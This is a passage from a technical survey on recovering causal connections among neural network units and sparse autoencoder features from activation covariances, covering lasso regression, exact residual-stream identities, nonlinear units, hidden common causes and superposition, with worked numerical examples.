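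Shojaie and Michailidis compared the graphical lasso with regression in the known variable order, using 100 observations from a random DAG with 50 variables. The false positive rate was 8% for the graphical lasso and 1% for the regression. They counted the extra edges of the moral graph as errors, although the graphical lasso is designed to find them.

Their theorem still assumes that the relations are linear and that each error is independent of all the earlier units. Independence fails if a common cause is missing. The earlier units must also leave a minimum share of each unit's variance unexplained, so the theorem does not cover a unit that they determine exactly. Real connections must be strong enough to detect, and no unit may have too many inputs for the sample size. The lasso also requires the irrepresentability condition among the earlier units. Knowing the order does not help meet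 this condition in the X3 example, because all the candidates are upstream of the target. Shojaie and Michailidis prove that the adaptive lasso can avoid the condition, but only for a sparser network.

The researcher must also decide which earlier units to include. The layer immediately before a unit is not enough, because the residual stream lets earlier layers feed the unit directly. Suppose A in layer 1 feeds both B in layer 2 and C in layer 3 with weights of 0.8, and all three have variance 1. Regressing C on layer 2 alone gives B a coefficient of 0.64, although B does not feed C. Adding A to the regression reduces that coefficient to zero. In a transformer, the candidates should also include units at earlier tokens, since attention moves information between positions. But including many layers brings back the problem of near-copies of the same feature.

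### Units in the same layer

The layer order does not rank units within a layer. This does not matter for neurons in the same MLP layer, which compute their values in parallel from the same inputs. *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings* (Shojaie and Chen, 2024) shows that when the units of a layer do not feed one another, regressing each unit on the earlier units identifies the correct connections, even if the regression also includes the other units in its layer.

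Both regressions can produce false connections if a "layer" contains several successive steps, for example when a researcher groups attention heads with the MLP neurons that read their output. Suppose an earlier unit X feeds a head H, which feeds a neuron N. Regressing N on earlier units alone produces a false connection from X to N, because H is not among the candidates. Including the other units in the group fixes this but can create another error. If an earlier unit Y feeds N but not H, regressing H on Y and N produces a false connection from Y to H, because Y and H both feed N. Shojaie and Chen run both regressions, keep the connections that appear in both, and test those further. In a transformer, it is simpler to treat the attention heads and the MLP neurons as separate layers.

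When units within a group may feed one another, the order of the groups can still determine some of the directions between them. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) gives an example with seven links in which the independences alone determine two directions, and sorting the variables into three ordered groups determines six. The order gives the direction of every link between groups, which in turn determines the direction of some links within a group. If X feeds A, and B is linked to A but not to X, then A must feed B. If B fed A instead, the two arrows into A would form a v-structure that the data rule out.

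When two SAE features are in the same layer, neither feeds the other, because the encoder computes both from the same activation vector. If they are still correlated after regression on the earlier layers, the correlation must have some other source, such as overlapping encoder directions, a nonlinear effect of the earlier units, or an input that the researcher left out of the regression.

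## What do covariances miss when activations are exact, nonlinear functions of the input?

The linear structural equation model gives every variable an error of its own. A neural network has no such errors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a causal model,

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. All the randomness comes from the choice of input, so on a fixed prompt each activation has only one possible value. (A chatbot's replies can still vary, because software picks each token at random from the probabilities that the model outputs.)

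### Exact sums in the residual stream

The residual stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the layer's output. If a researcher measures all three, the stream after minus the stream before minus the output is always zero. The covariance matrix is then singular, so its inverse, the precision matrix, does not exist.

Any method that still returns a graph must regularise, meaning that it alters the problem until it has a solution. Let A be one coordinate of the stream before a layer, B the layer's output at that coordinate, and C = A + B the stream after it. Suppose that A and B are independent with variance 1. With unlimited data, four common choices give these partial correlations:

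| Method | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to each variance, then invert | −0.97 | 0.99 |
| Graphical lasso, λ = 0.1 | −0.51 | 0.75 |
| Graphical lasso, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.80 | −0.32 |

The result is the same for B and C as for A and C. The graphical lasso drops the false A–B edge only for penalties of at least 0.27. The pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for a missing inverse, reverses both signs. Every row uses the exact covariance matrix, so more data would not help decide which row to trust. In practice, a model rounds its sums, so the identity holds only approximately and software may invert the matrix without a warning. The resulting inverse then depends heavily on rounding errors.

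There are many of these identities, even in a model with 12 layers and a stream of width 768, where each layer has an attention step and an MLP step. Recording the stream before and after every step, plus each step's output, gives 37,632 variables. They satisfy 18,432 exact linear relations, so at most 19,200 of them can vary freely. Individual attention heads add more relations. According to Anthropic's framework, a head often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions. If a 64-dimensional head writes to all 768 coordinates, at least 704 coordinates of its output are exact linear combinations of the others.

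A researcher can remove the identities between steps by recording only the token embedding and each step's output, since the stream is their sum, but this makes the graph denser. A last-layer neuron that reads 20 coordinates of the stream has 20 inputs if the stream is recorded and 480 if it isn't, because each coordinate is the sum of the embedding and 23 earlier outputs.

### Exact relations and faithfulness

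Nonlinear relations usually leave the covariance matrix invertible, but they can still cause errors in methods that search for independences. The PC algorithm, a standard search of this kind, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever conditioning on other variables makes the pair independent.

Suppose X feeds Y and Y feeds Z, with Y = f(X) and some noise in Z. Given X, Y is constant and therefore independent of Z, so the algorithm deletes the true link between Y and Z. It also correctly deletes the link between X and Z, because X affects Z only through Y. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) points out that both deletions occur. Z is left with no links, even though it depends on both X and Y.

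In a transformer, the full prompt determines every activation, so any two activations are independent given the prompt. Any two activations computed after a given layer are also independent given the residual stream at that layer across all token positions. A perfect independence test that could condition on enough variables would therefore delete every link among the later layers.

Partial correlations sometimes avoid this error because they account only for linear dependence. Let X be Gaussian with variance 1, let Y be X when X is positive and zero otherwise, and let Z be Y plus noise with variance 0.1. X determines Y completely, but a linear prediction from X misses 27% of Y's variance. The partial correlation of Y and Z given X is therefore 0.69, while that of X and Z given Y is zero, so the partial correlations give the correct graph, in which X is connected to Z only through Y. This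 works because Y is a nonlinear function of X. If Y were 2X, the partial correlation of Y and Z given X would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a second example that closely resembles the residual stream. V3 is the sum of V1 and V2, and a later variable V4 depends on V3. Since V1 and V2 together determine V3, the PC algorithm deletes the link from V3 to V4. The algorithm similarly missed links in census data on 3,000 people that included both annual income and the same income multiplied by a fixed adjustment factor. It linked the two income variables to each other but found no link from either to age, sex or occupation.

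Li and colleagues propose comparing whole graphs by a score instead of deleting links one at a time. An exhaustive search succeeds if the true graph and its Markov equivalents have fewer links than any other graph that fits the data. This condition can hold for the sum. If V3 is the only direct input to V4, the true graph needs one link into V4, while explaining V4 from V1 and V2 takes two. The condition fails for the chain with Y = f(X), because a graph in which X feeds both Y and Z fits equally well and also has two links.

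The usual score fails too, because it contains the logarithm of the unexplained variance, which is minus infinity for an exact relation. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the variance, another form of regularisation. Their main theorem guarantees recovery of the links of variables that have their own noise, up to Markov equivalence and under further conditions, but it does not cover the links inside a group of variables that determine one another. If a researcher measures enough of a transformer, every unit beyond the input belongs to such a group.

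Exhaustive search is also slow. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) extended it to hundreds of variables by first using the non-zero entries of the precision matrix to rule out most links. That step relies on assumptions weaker than faithfulness, but it requires a precision matrix. Software can at least detect the linear identities. According to its documentation, causal-learn's *DGES*, an implementation of Li and colleagues' method, searches for them using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

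Another option is to treat a whole layer's activation vector as one node. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can hold between vectors even if exact relations within them violate it. But we would learn very little about a circuit from a graph of whole layers.

### Paths that cancel

Faithfulness also fails when two paths cancel, as in Peters and Bühlmann's three-variable example. Marx, Gretton and Mooij explain in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) that no independence test can detect this kind of cancellation, because the wrong graph fits all the independences in the data. They add that faithfulness violations appear surprisingly often in finite samples.

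Anthropic reported hints that some heads and neurons in trained models clear space in the residual stream by reading a direction and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies such cancellation in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. It shows that a common method of measuring a component's effect on the output can mislead, because it assumes that whatever the component writes stays in the stream.

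Cancellation also affects how large a circuit appears. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counted how many components account for 90% of a prediction. Some contributions cancel, and the count changed by two to three orders of magnitude depending on the convention for adding them up.

Exact dependence and cancellation together cause larger errors than either does alone. Suppose one component writes X to the stream, a second reads it and writes E = −0.95X, and a later unit reads the sum. The true weights on X and E are both 1, but a weight of 0.05 on X alone makes identical predictions with a much smaller lasso penalty. The lasso therefore returns one weak connection instead of two strong ones, at any sample size. If E had some noise of its own, a regression on both could separate them.

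### What is provable for linear models with exact relations

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate errors with independent random sources that several variables may share. Each variable is a linear combination of earlier variables and sources. Yang and colleagues require that, for each direct cause of a variable, the variable contain at least one source that the cause lacks. The sum C = A + B meets this requirement if A and B come from different sources, since C contains the sources of both. Y = 2X does not, and Yang and colleagues note that observations cannot reveal the direction of an exact relation between two variables.

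Within this class, Yang and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the data to determine all the connections. Roughly, one condition is that each possible cause of a variable must bring in a source that no other possible cause does. Their approach also requires recovering how much of each source every variable contains. Covariances are not enough for this, because many different mixtures produce the same covariance matrix. Independent component analysis can recover the mixture if the sources are not Gaussian. The theorem covers only linear models, so it applies to sums in the residual stream but not to the nonlinear steps between them.

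Exactness can help when the causal graph is already known. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that some causal effects become identifiable once one knows that certain variables are exact functions of their parents, even if the functions themselves are unknown. Some of those variables also no longer need to be measured.

### When exactness helps

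When the order of the variables is known, regression benefits from the absence of noise. If y is an exact weighted sum of the measured inputs, y = w·x, and the inputs' covariance matrix is invertible, ordinary least squares recovers w exactly, without requiring sparsity or the irrepresentability condition. With 768 inputs and a constant offset, 769 prompts are enough if they make that matrix invertible.

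Transformers contain many such steps. MLP neurons and SAE features compute an exact weighted sum before applying a nonlinear function, and attention heads compute their queries, keys and values (described below) as exact weighted sums too. For these steps, a researcher must record the inputs after any normalisation, because normalisation rescales the stream by a different factor for each token. Numerical precision is a practical limit, because a small rounding error in y becomes a large error in the estimated weights along directions in which the inputs barely vary.

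The output of an MLP neuron is a nonlinear function of its input, y = f(w·x), so a linear regression on x is the wrong model. According to *Structured signal recovery from non-linear and heavy-tailed measurements* (2016), David Brillinger proved in 1983 that such a regression can still return the right weights up to a common factor.

Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, give a short proof. Let the inputs be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and scale w so that g = w·x also has variance 1. Any other weighted sum v·x splits into two parts: (v·w)g and a remainder independent of g. The output depends only on g, so the remainder has no covariance with it. The covariance of v·x with y is therefore μ(v·w), where

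μ = E[f(g)g].

A purely linear unit with weights μw would have exactly the same covariances, so with unlimited data, regression returns μw. Plan and Vershynin extend the result to correlated Gaussian inputs. The factor μ depends on the function:

| Function f | μ | Variance of y that a linear prediction explains |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of g | 0.80 | 64% |
| g if positive, otherwise 0 (ReLU) | 0.50 | 73% |
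| ReLU with a threshold that g exceeds on 0.1% of inputs | 0.001 | 0.7% |
| g² | 0 | 0% |

The variance that the linear prediction misses acts like noise, even though the unit is noiseless. Plan and Vershynin show that on the order of k log(p/k) samples are enough to estimate a weight vector accurately when k of its p weights are non-zero, but the constant depends on the function. The main term of their bound implies that the rarely active unit in the third row needs about 400 times as many samples as the plain ReLU for the same relative accuracy. No sample is large enough for the unit in the last row, because its covariances are all zero.

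The ordinary lasso can also recover the set of inputs to such a unit. *L1-Regularized Least Squares for Support Recovery of High Dimensional Single Index Models* (Neykov, Liu and Cai, 2015) proves this for Gaussian inputs, assuming the irrepresentability condition, a non-zero μ and a sample size of at least order k log(p − k). A nonlinear function therefore interferes surprisingly little with recovery as long as the inputs are Gaussian.

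### Why real inputs break the result

The proof depends on the remainder being unrelated to g. Neykov and colleagues require only that the average of every other weighted sum, given g, be a linear function of g. Elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, meet this requirement. Some have heavy tails, and *Structured Recovery with Heavy-tailed Measurements* (2018) proves recovery for such inputs if μ is not zero. There is no general guarantee outside this family, and *The Mismatch Principle* (2018) lists inconsistency with non-Gaussian inputs as a shortcoming of the method.

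SAE features are far from elliptical, since they are zero on most tokens and never negative. Let A be 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 on legal text and 0 otherwise. A downstream unit detects French legal text by computing

y = max(A + C − 1, 0).

Suppose a third upstream feature B is 1 if the text is French, legal or both. B does not feed y, but y equals A + C − B on every possible input. A linear regression therefore fits perfectly with weights of 1 on A, 1 on C and −1 on B, which makes the false connection as strong as the true ones. As long as all four kinds of text occur (French only, legal only, both and neither), the covariance matrix of A, B and C is invertible, so these weights are the only solution and more samples would not change them. Knowing the layer order would not help either, because B is upstream of y.

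The mistake came from fitting a linear model. A regression that allowed a threshold could represent the true calculation, but its fit still could not distinguish between two descriptions that make identical predictions.

### Multiplication

Products cause the opposite error, in which a real connection is invisible. Let Y = AB, where A and B are independent with mean zero. The covariance of A and Y is

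E[A · AB] = E[A²] E[B] = 0,

and the same holds for B. All three variables are uncorrelated, so the precision matrix has no off-diagonal entries and the graph has no edges. With unlimited data, the lasso and the graphical lasso would both return an empty graph.

If the means are not zero, part of the relation becomes visible. The covariance of A and Y is then the mean of B times the variance of A. With variances of 1 and equal means:

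| Mean of A and of B | Correlation of A and Y | Variance of Y that a linear prediction explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 95% |

The estimated weight of A is the mean of B, so it depends on the choice of prompts. It would be positive in a collection of texts where B is usually positive and negative where B is usually negative.

SAE features have positive means, so products of them do show up in covariances, but the correlations can be very weak. If features A and B are independent and each is 1 on 0.1% of tokens and 0 otherwise, their product correlates with each of them at only 0.03.

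Other statistics can sometimes find what covariances miss. If A and B are Gaussian, the squares of A and Y are correlated. But if A and B are fair coins with values 1 and −1, then A, B and their product are pairwise independent, and only a test on all three together can find the relation. Marx and colleagues prove that, for such triples, the data do not determine which variable is the common effect of the other two, even after the relation is detected. In a transformer, the layer order can settle this. Adding the product AB as a candidate input also reveals the relation, but, as with Loh and Wainwright's method, a large dictionary has too many products to try them all easily.

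Attention multiplies activations at two stages. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one. These dot products determine each token's weight, and the head then multiplies each token's value by its weight.

Suppose a head copies the value of one of two earlier tokens, v₁ or v₂. Let a be 1 if it chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second, with equal probability. Its output is

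a v₁ + (1 − a) v₂.

If the values are independent of each other and of the choice a, with mean zero and variance 1, each value has a correlation of 0.5 with the output, while a has a correlation of zero with it. A covariance matrix can therefore show what information the head copies without showing which activations decide where it copies from.

The gated MLP layers in many recent models behave similarly. A gated neuron multiplies one weighted sum of its inputs by a nonlinear function of another. Suppose the two sums, g₁ and g₂, are independent standard Gaussian variables and the neuron computes max(g₁, 0) · g₂. Its output has a correlation of 0.56 with g₂ and none with g₁, so a regression would recover the direction of the weights behind g₂ but would not detect the effect of g₁.

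## What happens when some causes are not measured?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the researcher has measured every relevant variable. Recorded activations always leave some out, and two units that share an omitted cause will usually correlate even if neither feeds into the other. Statisticians have developed methods for this problem, but these methods work best when there are few omitted causes and each affects many measured units. It is unclear whether the omitted causes in a language model fit this description.

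### What an activation dataset leaves out

A typical dataset has one row per token and one column per feature, so each row covers only one position in the text. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the features at those positions are unmeasured causes. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, the 500th token of a text has about 8 million such causes in each layer.

Many datasets also cover only part of the model. For example, *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) studies 24,576 features from a single SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and leaves other layers to future work. Its dataset therefore excludes everything that feeds those features.

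The SAE's reconstruction error is an unmeasured cause, because it affects later features but has no entry in the features' covariance matrix. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) represents the residual stream as x = decode(a) + e, where a is the list of feature activations and e is the reconstruction error. Its experiments hold e fixed while switching features off, so later layers still receive it.

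The content of the prompt is a common cause of many features. Candès and Soltanolkotabi (2012), in *Discussion*, give a similar example from finance. If several companies depend on the same source of energy, their stock prices may appear dependent even if they are independent given the energy price.

Unlike a neuroscientist, an AI researcher can measure most of these variables, because the model computes them. But including more layers adds more near-copies of the same feature, and recording x, a and e together makes the covariance matrix singular. The content of a prompt can't be recorded as a single number, but it reaches later layers only through earlier ones, so recording the whole residual stream at an earlier layer, at every position, would in principle account for it.

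### How a hidden cause fills in the precision matrix

Divide the variables into a measured group O and a hidden group H. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of all of them and K its inverse, each split into blocks. Since K times Σ is the identity matrix, two of the blocks give

K_O Σ_O + K_OH Σ_HO = I,

K_HO Σ_O + K_H Σ_HO = 0.

The second equation gives Σ_HO = −K_H⁻¹ K_HO Σ_O. Substituting this into the first gives

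Σ_O⁻¹ = K_O − K_OH K_H⁻¹ K_HO.

The left side is the precision matrix that a researcher would compute from the measured units. We can write the right side as D − L. D contains the direct links between measured units, and it is sparse if the full graph is. L contains the effect of the hidden variables. It usually has few zeros, but its rank is at most the number of hidden variables. Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) build their method on this sparse-minus-low-rank form in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*. The identity holds for any distribution if K exists.

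Suppose one hidden cause H with variance 1 feeds p measured units, each equal to H plus its own independent noise of variance 1. Each unit has variance 2 and every pair has covariance 1, so the correlation between any two units is 0.5. The measured units have no direct links to each other, so D is the identity matrix. Every entry of K_OH is −1 and K_H is p + 1, so every entry of L is 1/(p + 1). The precision matrix of the measured units therefore has p/(p + 1) on its diagonal and −1/(p + 1) everywhere else, and every partial correlation is 1/p.

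| Units that the cause affects | Correlation | Partial correlation | False edges | Samples that put a false edge three standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | About 30 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 45 | About 900 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 190 | About 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 499,500 | About 9 million |

When a hidden cause affects many units, the partial correlations are small because its value can be estimated almost exactly from the other units. They stay small even if the cause is stronger. If each unit equals a times H plus noise, the partial correlation is a²/(1 + (p − 1)a²), which never exceeds 1/(p − 1). The earlier mixture of code and prose had the same covariance matrix, with the type of text as the hidden cause.

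The graphical lasso performs poorly on this example. With unlimited data, it connects every pair of units at any penalty below 1 and no pair at any penalty above 1.

### Separating direct links from hidden causes

Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimate D and L together. Given the sample covariance matrix Σ̂, they minimise

trace((D − L)Σ̂) − log det(D − L) + λ(γ Σ|D_ij| + trace(L)),

where D − L must be positive definite and L must have no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms are the same Gaussian likelihood as in the graphical lasso. The penalty on the entries of D makes it sparse. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets many of them to zero and gives L a low rank. The number γ sets the balance between the two penalties.

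Even with the exact covariance matrix, the split into D and L may not be unique. Ten units with a direct link between every pair, where each link has an entry of −1/11 in the precision matrix, have exactly the same covariances as ten units that share one hidden cause. A hidden cause that affects only two units can't be distinguished from a direct link between them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore require that the direct graph contain no dense cluster and that each hidden effect be spread over many units.

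They express these requirements with two numbers. The first, μ, is at most the largest number of non-zero entries in any row of D, and equals it if every row has the same number. The second, ξ, is the largest entry possible in a small change to L that preserves its rank, once the change is scaled so that its spectral norm (its largest singular value) is 1. ξ is close to 0 if the hidden effects are spread evenly and equals 1 if one of them falls on a single unit. If μξ is below 1/2, no small change to D can equal such a change to L, so the split is unique among nearby ones.

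In the one-cause example, ξ is about 2/√p. If every row of D has 20 non-zero entries, μξ is below 1/2 only when there are more than 6,400 units. The estimator's guarantee has much stricter conditions. It also requires a version of irrepresentability, and even in the best case μξ can be at most 1/54, which requires about 4.7 million units, several times the number in McDougall and colleagues' largest SAEs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work on smaller problems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

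When the conditions hold and there is enough data, the method recovers the signs of all the direct links and the number of hidden causes. It can't identify the causes themselves, because many different sets of hidden variables produce the same L.

### Objections in the published discussion

The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper with several commentaries and a reply. The most common objection was that the method needs too much data. Candès and Soltanolkotabi estimated that the theorem needs very roughly d⁴p samples, where p is the number of units and d is the largest number of links per unit, while the graphical lasso needs about d² log p if nothing is hidden. For 10,000 units and d = 20, that is 1.6 billion samples versus 3,700. They asked whether a researcher who allows for hidden causes needs the larger number of samples even when there are none.

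Ren and Zhou (2012), in *Discussion*, object that the theorem requires direct links to be too strong. Each link's entry in D must be at least of order √(p/n), compared with √((log p)/n) for the ordinary problem. With p = 10,000 units and n = 1,000,000 samples, these thresholds are about 0.1 and 0.003. Ren and Zhou also find the irrepresentability condition hard to check, and could not tell whether the method or only its analysis was at fault.

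In *Rejoinder*, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) reply that an accurate estimate of L as a whole needs at least on the order of p samples, because the sample covariance matrix has an error of order √(p/n). They accept that finding only the direct links might take far fewer samples, and suggest that ruling out hidden causes may require extra data. The number of samples needed is less of a problem with a language model than in most scientific studies, because running the model on more text easily produces more samples.

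Wainwright (2012), in *Discussion*, raises a problem that more samples would not solve. Take a precision matrix with a unique split and add δzzᵀ, where z has only a few non-zero entries. The added matrix is both sparse and of rank one, so it could belong to either D or L, and the exact split is no longer unique, however small δ is. If z has two non-zero entries, the added matrix corresponds to a cause shared by two units. Wainwright proposes accepting estimates whose error is proportional to δ. This standard seems reasonable for a circuit, since very weak links rarely matter, but a strong cause shared by two units would still look like a strong link.

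The graphs can also be unstable. In *Discussion*, Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012) tried a variant that fixes the number of hidden causes in advance and applied it to the stock returns used in the original paper. The resulting graph had 136 edges. When they refitted it to 2,000 random resamples of the data, only 28 edges appeared in more than half of the refitted graphs, and 25 of those were also in the graph from the original method. They suspected that the original method would be about as unstable.

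According to the rejoinder by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Giraud and Tsybakov argued that hidden variables seemed to add little to what a sparse graph could express. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reply that their method helps most when hidden variables affect many measured ones. Giraud and Tsybakov had randomly chosen which variables to hide in a graph where most variables had few links.

The rejoinder also argues that methods that fit one unit at a time are poorly suited to this problem, because low rank is a property of the whole matrix. This criticism applies to the lasso regressions of Yin and colleagues. In the one-cause example with unlimited data, a lasso that predicts one unit from the others gives each of the others a weight of (1 − λ)/p, so it selects all of them at any penalty λ below 1.

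### Removing the weak edges

The weights in that example are wrong but tiny, so setting small weights to zero may be a simpler remedy. Wang and Allen (2021), in *Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables*, run the graphical lasso with a small penalty and then set every entry below a threshold in magnitude to zero. Suppose that 1,000 units share one cause and two of them also have a direct link, with an entry of −0.3 in D. In the precision matrix, that entry is −0.301 and the other off-diagonal entries are about −0.001, so almost any threshold between those two magnitudes keeps only the direct link. Raising the penalty instead would work less well, because it also shrinks the true links.

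The method does not require L to have low rank, and its theorem replaces irrepresentability with bounds on the eigenvalues of D. But it also assumes that the hidden variables change each covariance by at most about √(log p/n), a limit that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In the one-cause example they change every covariance by 1, so the assumption can hold only for the smallest samples. Ren and Zhou had proposed thresholding the CLIME estimate under an assumption that limits the entries of L instead of the changes in covariance. For 1,000 units, those entries are 0.001, which stays below √(log p/n) up to about 7 million samples. Beyond that, the false edges start to become detectable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this kind of assumption stringent, since hidden causes do not weaken as the sample grows.

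Wang and Allen say their method needs about s log p samples, where s is the number of non-zero off-diagonal entries of D. This is more than p whenever every unit has at least one link, although they describe it as less than the p samples of the earlier method. Their method needs fewer samples once the earlier method's factor of d⁴ is included. For 10,000 units with 19 neighbours each, s log p is about 1.75 million, while d⁴p is 1.6 billion.

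In their main simulations, each of 20 hidden variables was linked to all 30 measured ones, and the researchers gave every method the true number of edges. Thresholding recovered the graph better than the method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues in nearly all settings, including some where L was not low-rank. It also did better when the researchers instead chose the methods' settings from the data. Accuracy fell as they added hidden variables or strengthened their links. The basic set-up suits thresholding because each link to a hidden variable was only a fifth as strong as a direct link.

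They also analysed recordings of 227 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, with 115,735 time points, while the mouse watched moving gratings. The true connections were unknown, so they counted how many inferred edges joined neurons that respond to the same direction of movement:

| Method | Share of edges between neurons with the same preferred direction |
|---|---|
| Graphical lasso | 18% |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 29% |
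| Thresholded graphical lasso | 32% |

Neuroscientists think that neurons with the same preferred direction are more likely to have functional connections. But these neurons also respond to the same stimulus, which is a common cause, so a method that failed to remove common causes could also score well on this test. This test is weaker evidence than a comparison with known wiring, where unrecorded neurons cause the same difficulty.

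### Exact recovery and its limits

In October 2026, *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models*, by Chuansen Peng and Xiaojing Shen, extended the theory to allow L to have negative eigenvalues. These arise when a researcher conditions on a weighted sum of the units, for example by keeping only the prompts on which some combined score is near a fixed value. A and B became neighbours given their sum for the same reason. The paper's estimator therefore penalises the absolute values of L's eigenvalues. It also gives extreme samples less weight.

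Under a version of irrepresentability and with enough data, the solution is provably unique and contains no false edges. It also gives the correct sign for every sufficiently strong edge and the exact number of positive and negative eigenvalues in L, without thresholding. For a given ratio between the two penalties, at most one split of a precision matrix can satisfy the conditions of this result.

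The conditions that Peng and Shen can verify explicitly are strict. The covariance matrix that the method uses must be nearly a multiple of the identity, with each unit's absolute covariances with all the others adding up to at most about 1% of its variance. Ten units that share one cause far exceed this limit. If there is a single, evenly spread cause and each row of D has 20 non-zero entries, their explicit condition on spread also requires about 410,000 units.

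Peng and Shen also prove limits that apply to every method. Suppose there are 10,000 units and L has one non-zero eigenvalue, of size 1/400. With 100 million samples or fewer, any method will get the sign of that eigenvalue wrong at least a fifth of the time for some model in the class they study. Their own guarantee requires more data than this limit by a factor of order p log p/(μr), where r is the rank of L and μ now measures how unevenly its effects are spread. For r = 1 and μ = 6, the smallest value they consider, this factor is about 15,000. They trace the gap to two terms in their proof, so a better proof might close it.

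This gap concerns the signs of the eigenvalues in L. If every hidden variable is a common cause and the researcher has not conditioned on anything, the signs are all positive, so there is no need to estimate them. No method can reliably recover direct links weaker than about √(log p/n), and the guarantee covers links at least √(μr) times that strong, or about 8 times when μ = 6 and r = 10. The guarantee for direct links still depends on the larger sample size because the theorem guarantees recovery of D and L together.

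In simulations, the method needed far less data. With 100 variables, the version that doesn't require a known ordering of the variables, which SAE features lack, found the correct numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in half of the trials at about 500 samples. With 3,200 clean samples, its relative error in the precision matrix was 0.09. Methods that ignored the low-rank part stopped improving at about 0.30, because omitting a cause leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. The method did less well on heavy-tailed data, where a competitor based on ranks recovered the edges more accurately. This is a concern for neural networks because many models' activations include extreme values.

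### Are a model's hidden causes few and widespread?

The variables missing from an activation dataset probably include both kinds of cause. The language of a text affects a large share of the features. SAE error is also likely to affect many features, since every later feature is computed from the stream that contains it. In GPT-2 Small, this error has at most 768 dimensions, but that may still be too many hidden causes for the guarantee from Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The number they allow grows as p/d², which is about 61 for 24,576 features and d = 20, before constants.

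Omitting a layer is much worse. If the layer has 16,000 features and each feeds 20 of the measured ones, the rank of L could be as high as 16,000. With the loadings and noise of the one-cause example, each omitted feature would add 190 false edges with partial correlations of 0.05. A threshold above 0.05 would remove them, but also many real connections. In the earlier example of a unit with 768 equal inputs, each real connection had a partial correlation of only 0.036.

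No published study seems to have fitted the sparse-minus-low-rank model to a language model's activations and checked the result. The available evidence concerns the eigenvalues of covariance matrices. In some models, the largest eigenvalues mostly reflect massive activations. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the covariances of MLP activations with eigenvalues that fall as a power law, k^(−α). With α = 1.2 and 3,072 dimensions, the first ten directions hold about 54% of the variance, but the eleventh eigenvalue is still 89% as large as the tenth, so the spectrum gives no clear cutoff for counting unmeasured causes.

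This pattern may come from the text itself. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for the covariance of token embeddings from token frequencies, under simplifying assumptions. Paquette and Xiao (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that a layer with random weights and a polynomial nonlinearity nearly preserves the power-law exponent of Gaussian inputs. A trained layer could behave differently, but these results suggest that prompt content acts as many causes of gradually decreasing strength.

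The answer may also depend on the layer and on the SAE. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) finds that the covariance between token positions concentrates in fewer directions up to a certain depth, then spreads out again. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in toy models that an SAE with too few active features mixes correlated features. If one true feature correlates with many others, the SAE can mix part of it into the learned versions of all the others, which adds another shared cause.

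These spectra cannot settle the question, because a smooth spectrum can arise without hidden causes. For example, a long chain whose neighbours correlate at 0.8 has no hidden variables, yet its eigenvalues range smoothly from about 0.11 to 9. A more direct test would be to infer a graph from one layer, add the preceding layer's features to the dataset, infer the graph again, and count how many of the original edges disappear.

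## Can covariances find the features when a model has more features than neurons?

So far the units were known, and only the connections between them were unknown. A language model's features are harder because a researcher has to estimate them from the neurons before inferring their connections. The covariance matrix of the neurons is not enough to determine the features, even with unlimited data. The individual activation vectors contain more information, and under some conditions they are enough.

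### Reading features whose directions are known

The usual model of a layer is

h = Dz.

Here h lists the activations of the neurons, z lists the values of m features, and each column of D is the direction in which one feature changes the activations. If there are more features than neurons, these directions can't all be perpendicular to each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by two requirements: the directions overlap, and some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition if the feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neuron axes.

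If D is known, reading the features is a compressed sensing problem, with z as the sparse unknown and the neurons as the measurements. With at most k active features, about k log(m/k) neurons can be enough if the decoder searches for a sparse solution. But a later layer of the model may not do this search. The simplest alternative is a linear probe, which is a fixed weighted sum of the neurons, for each feature the layer uses.

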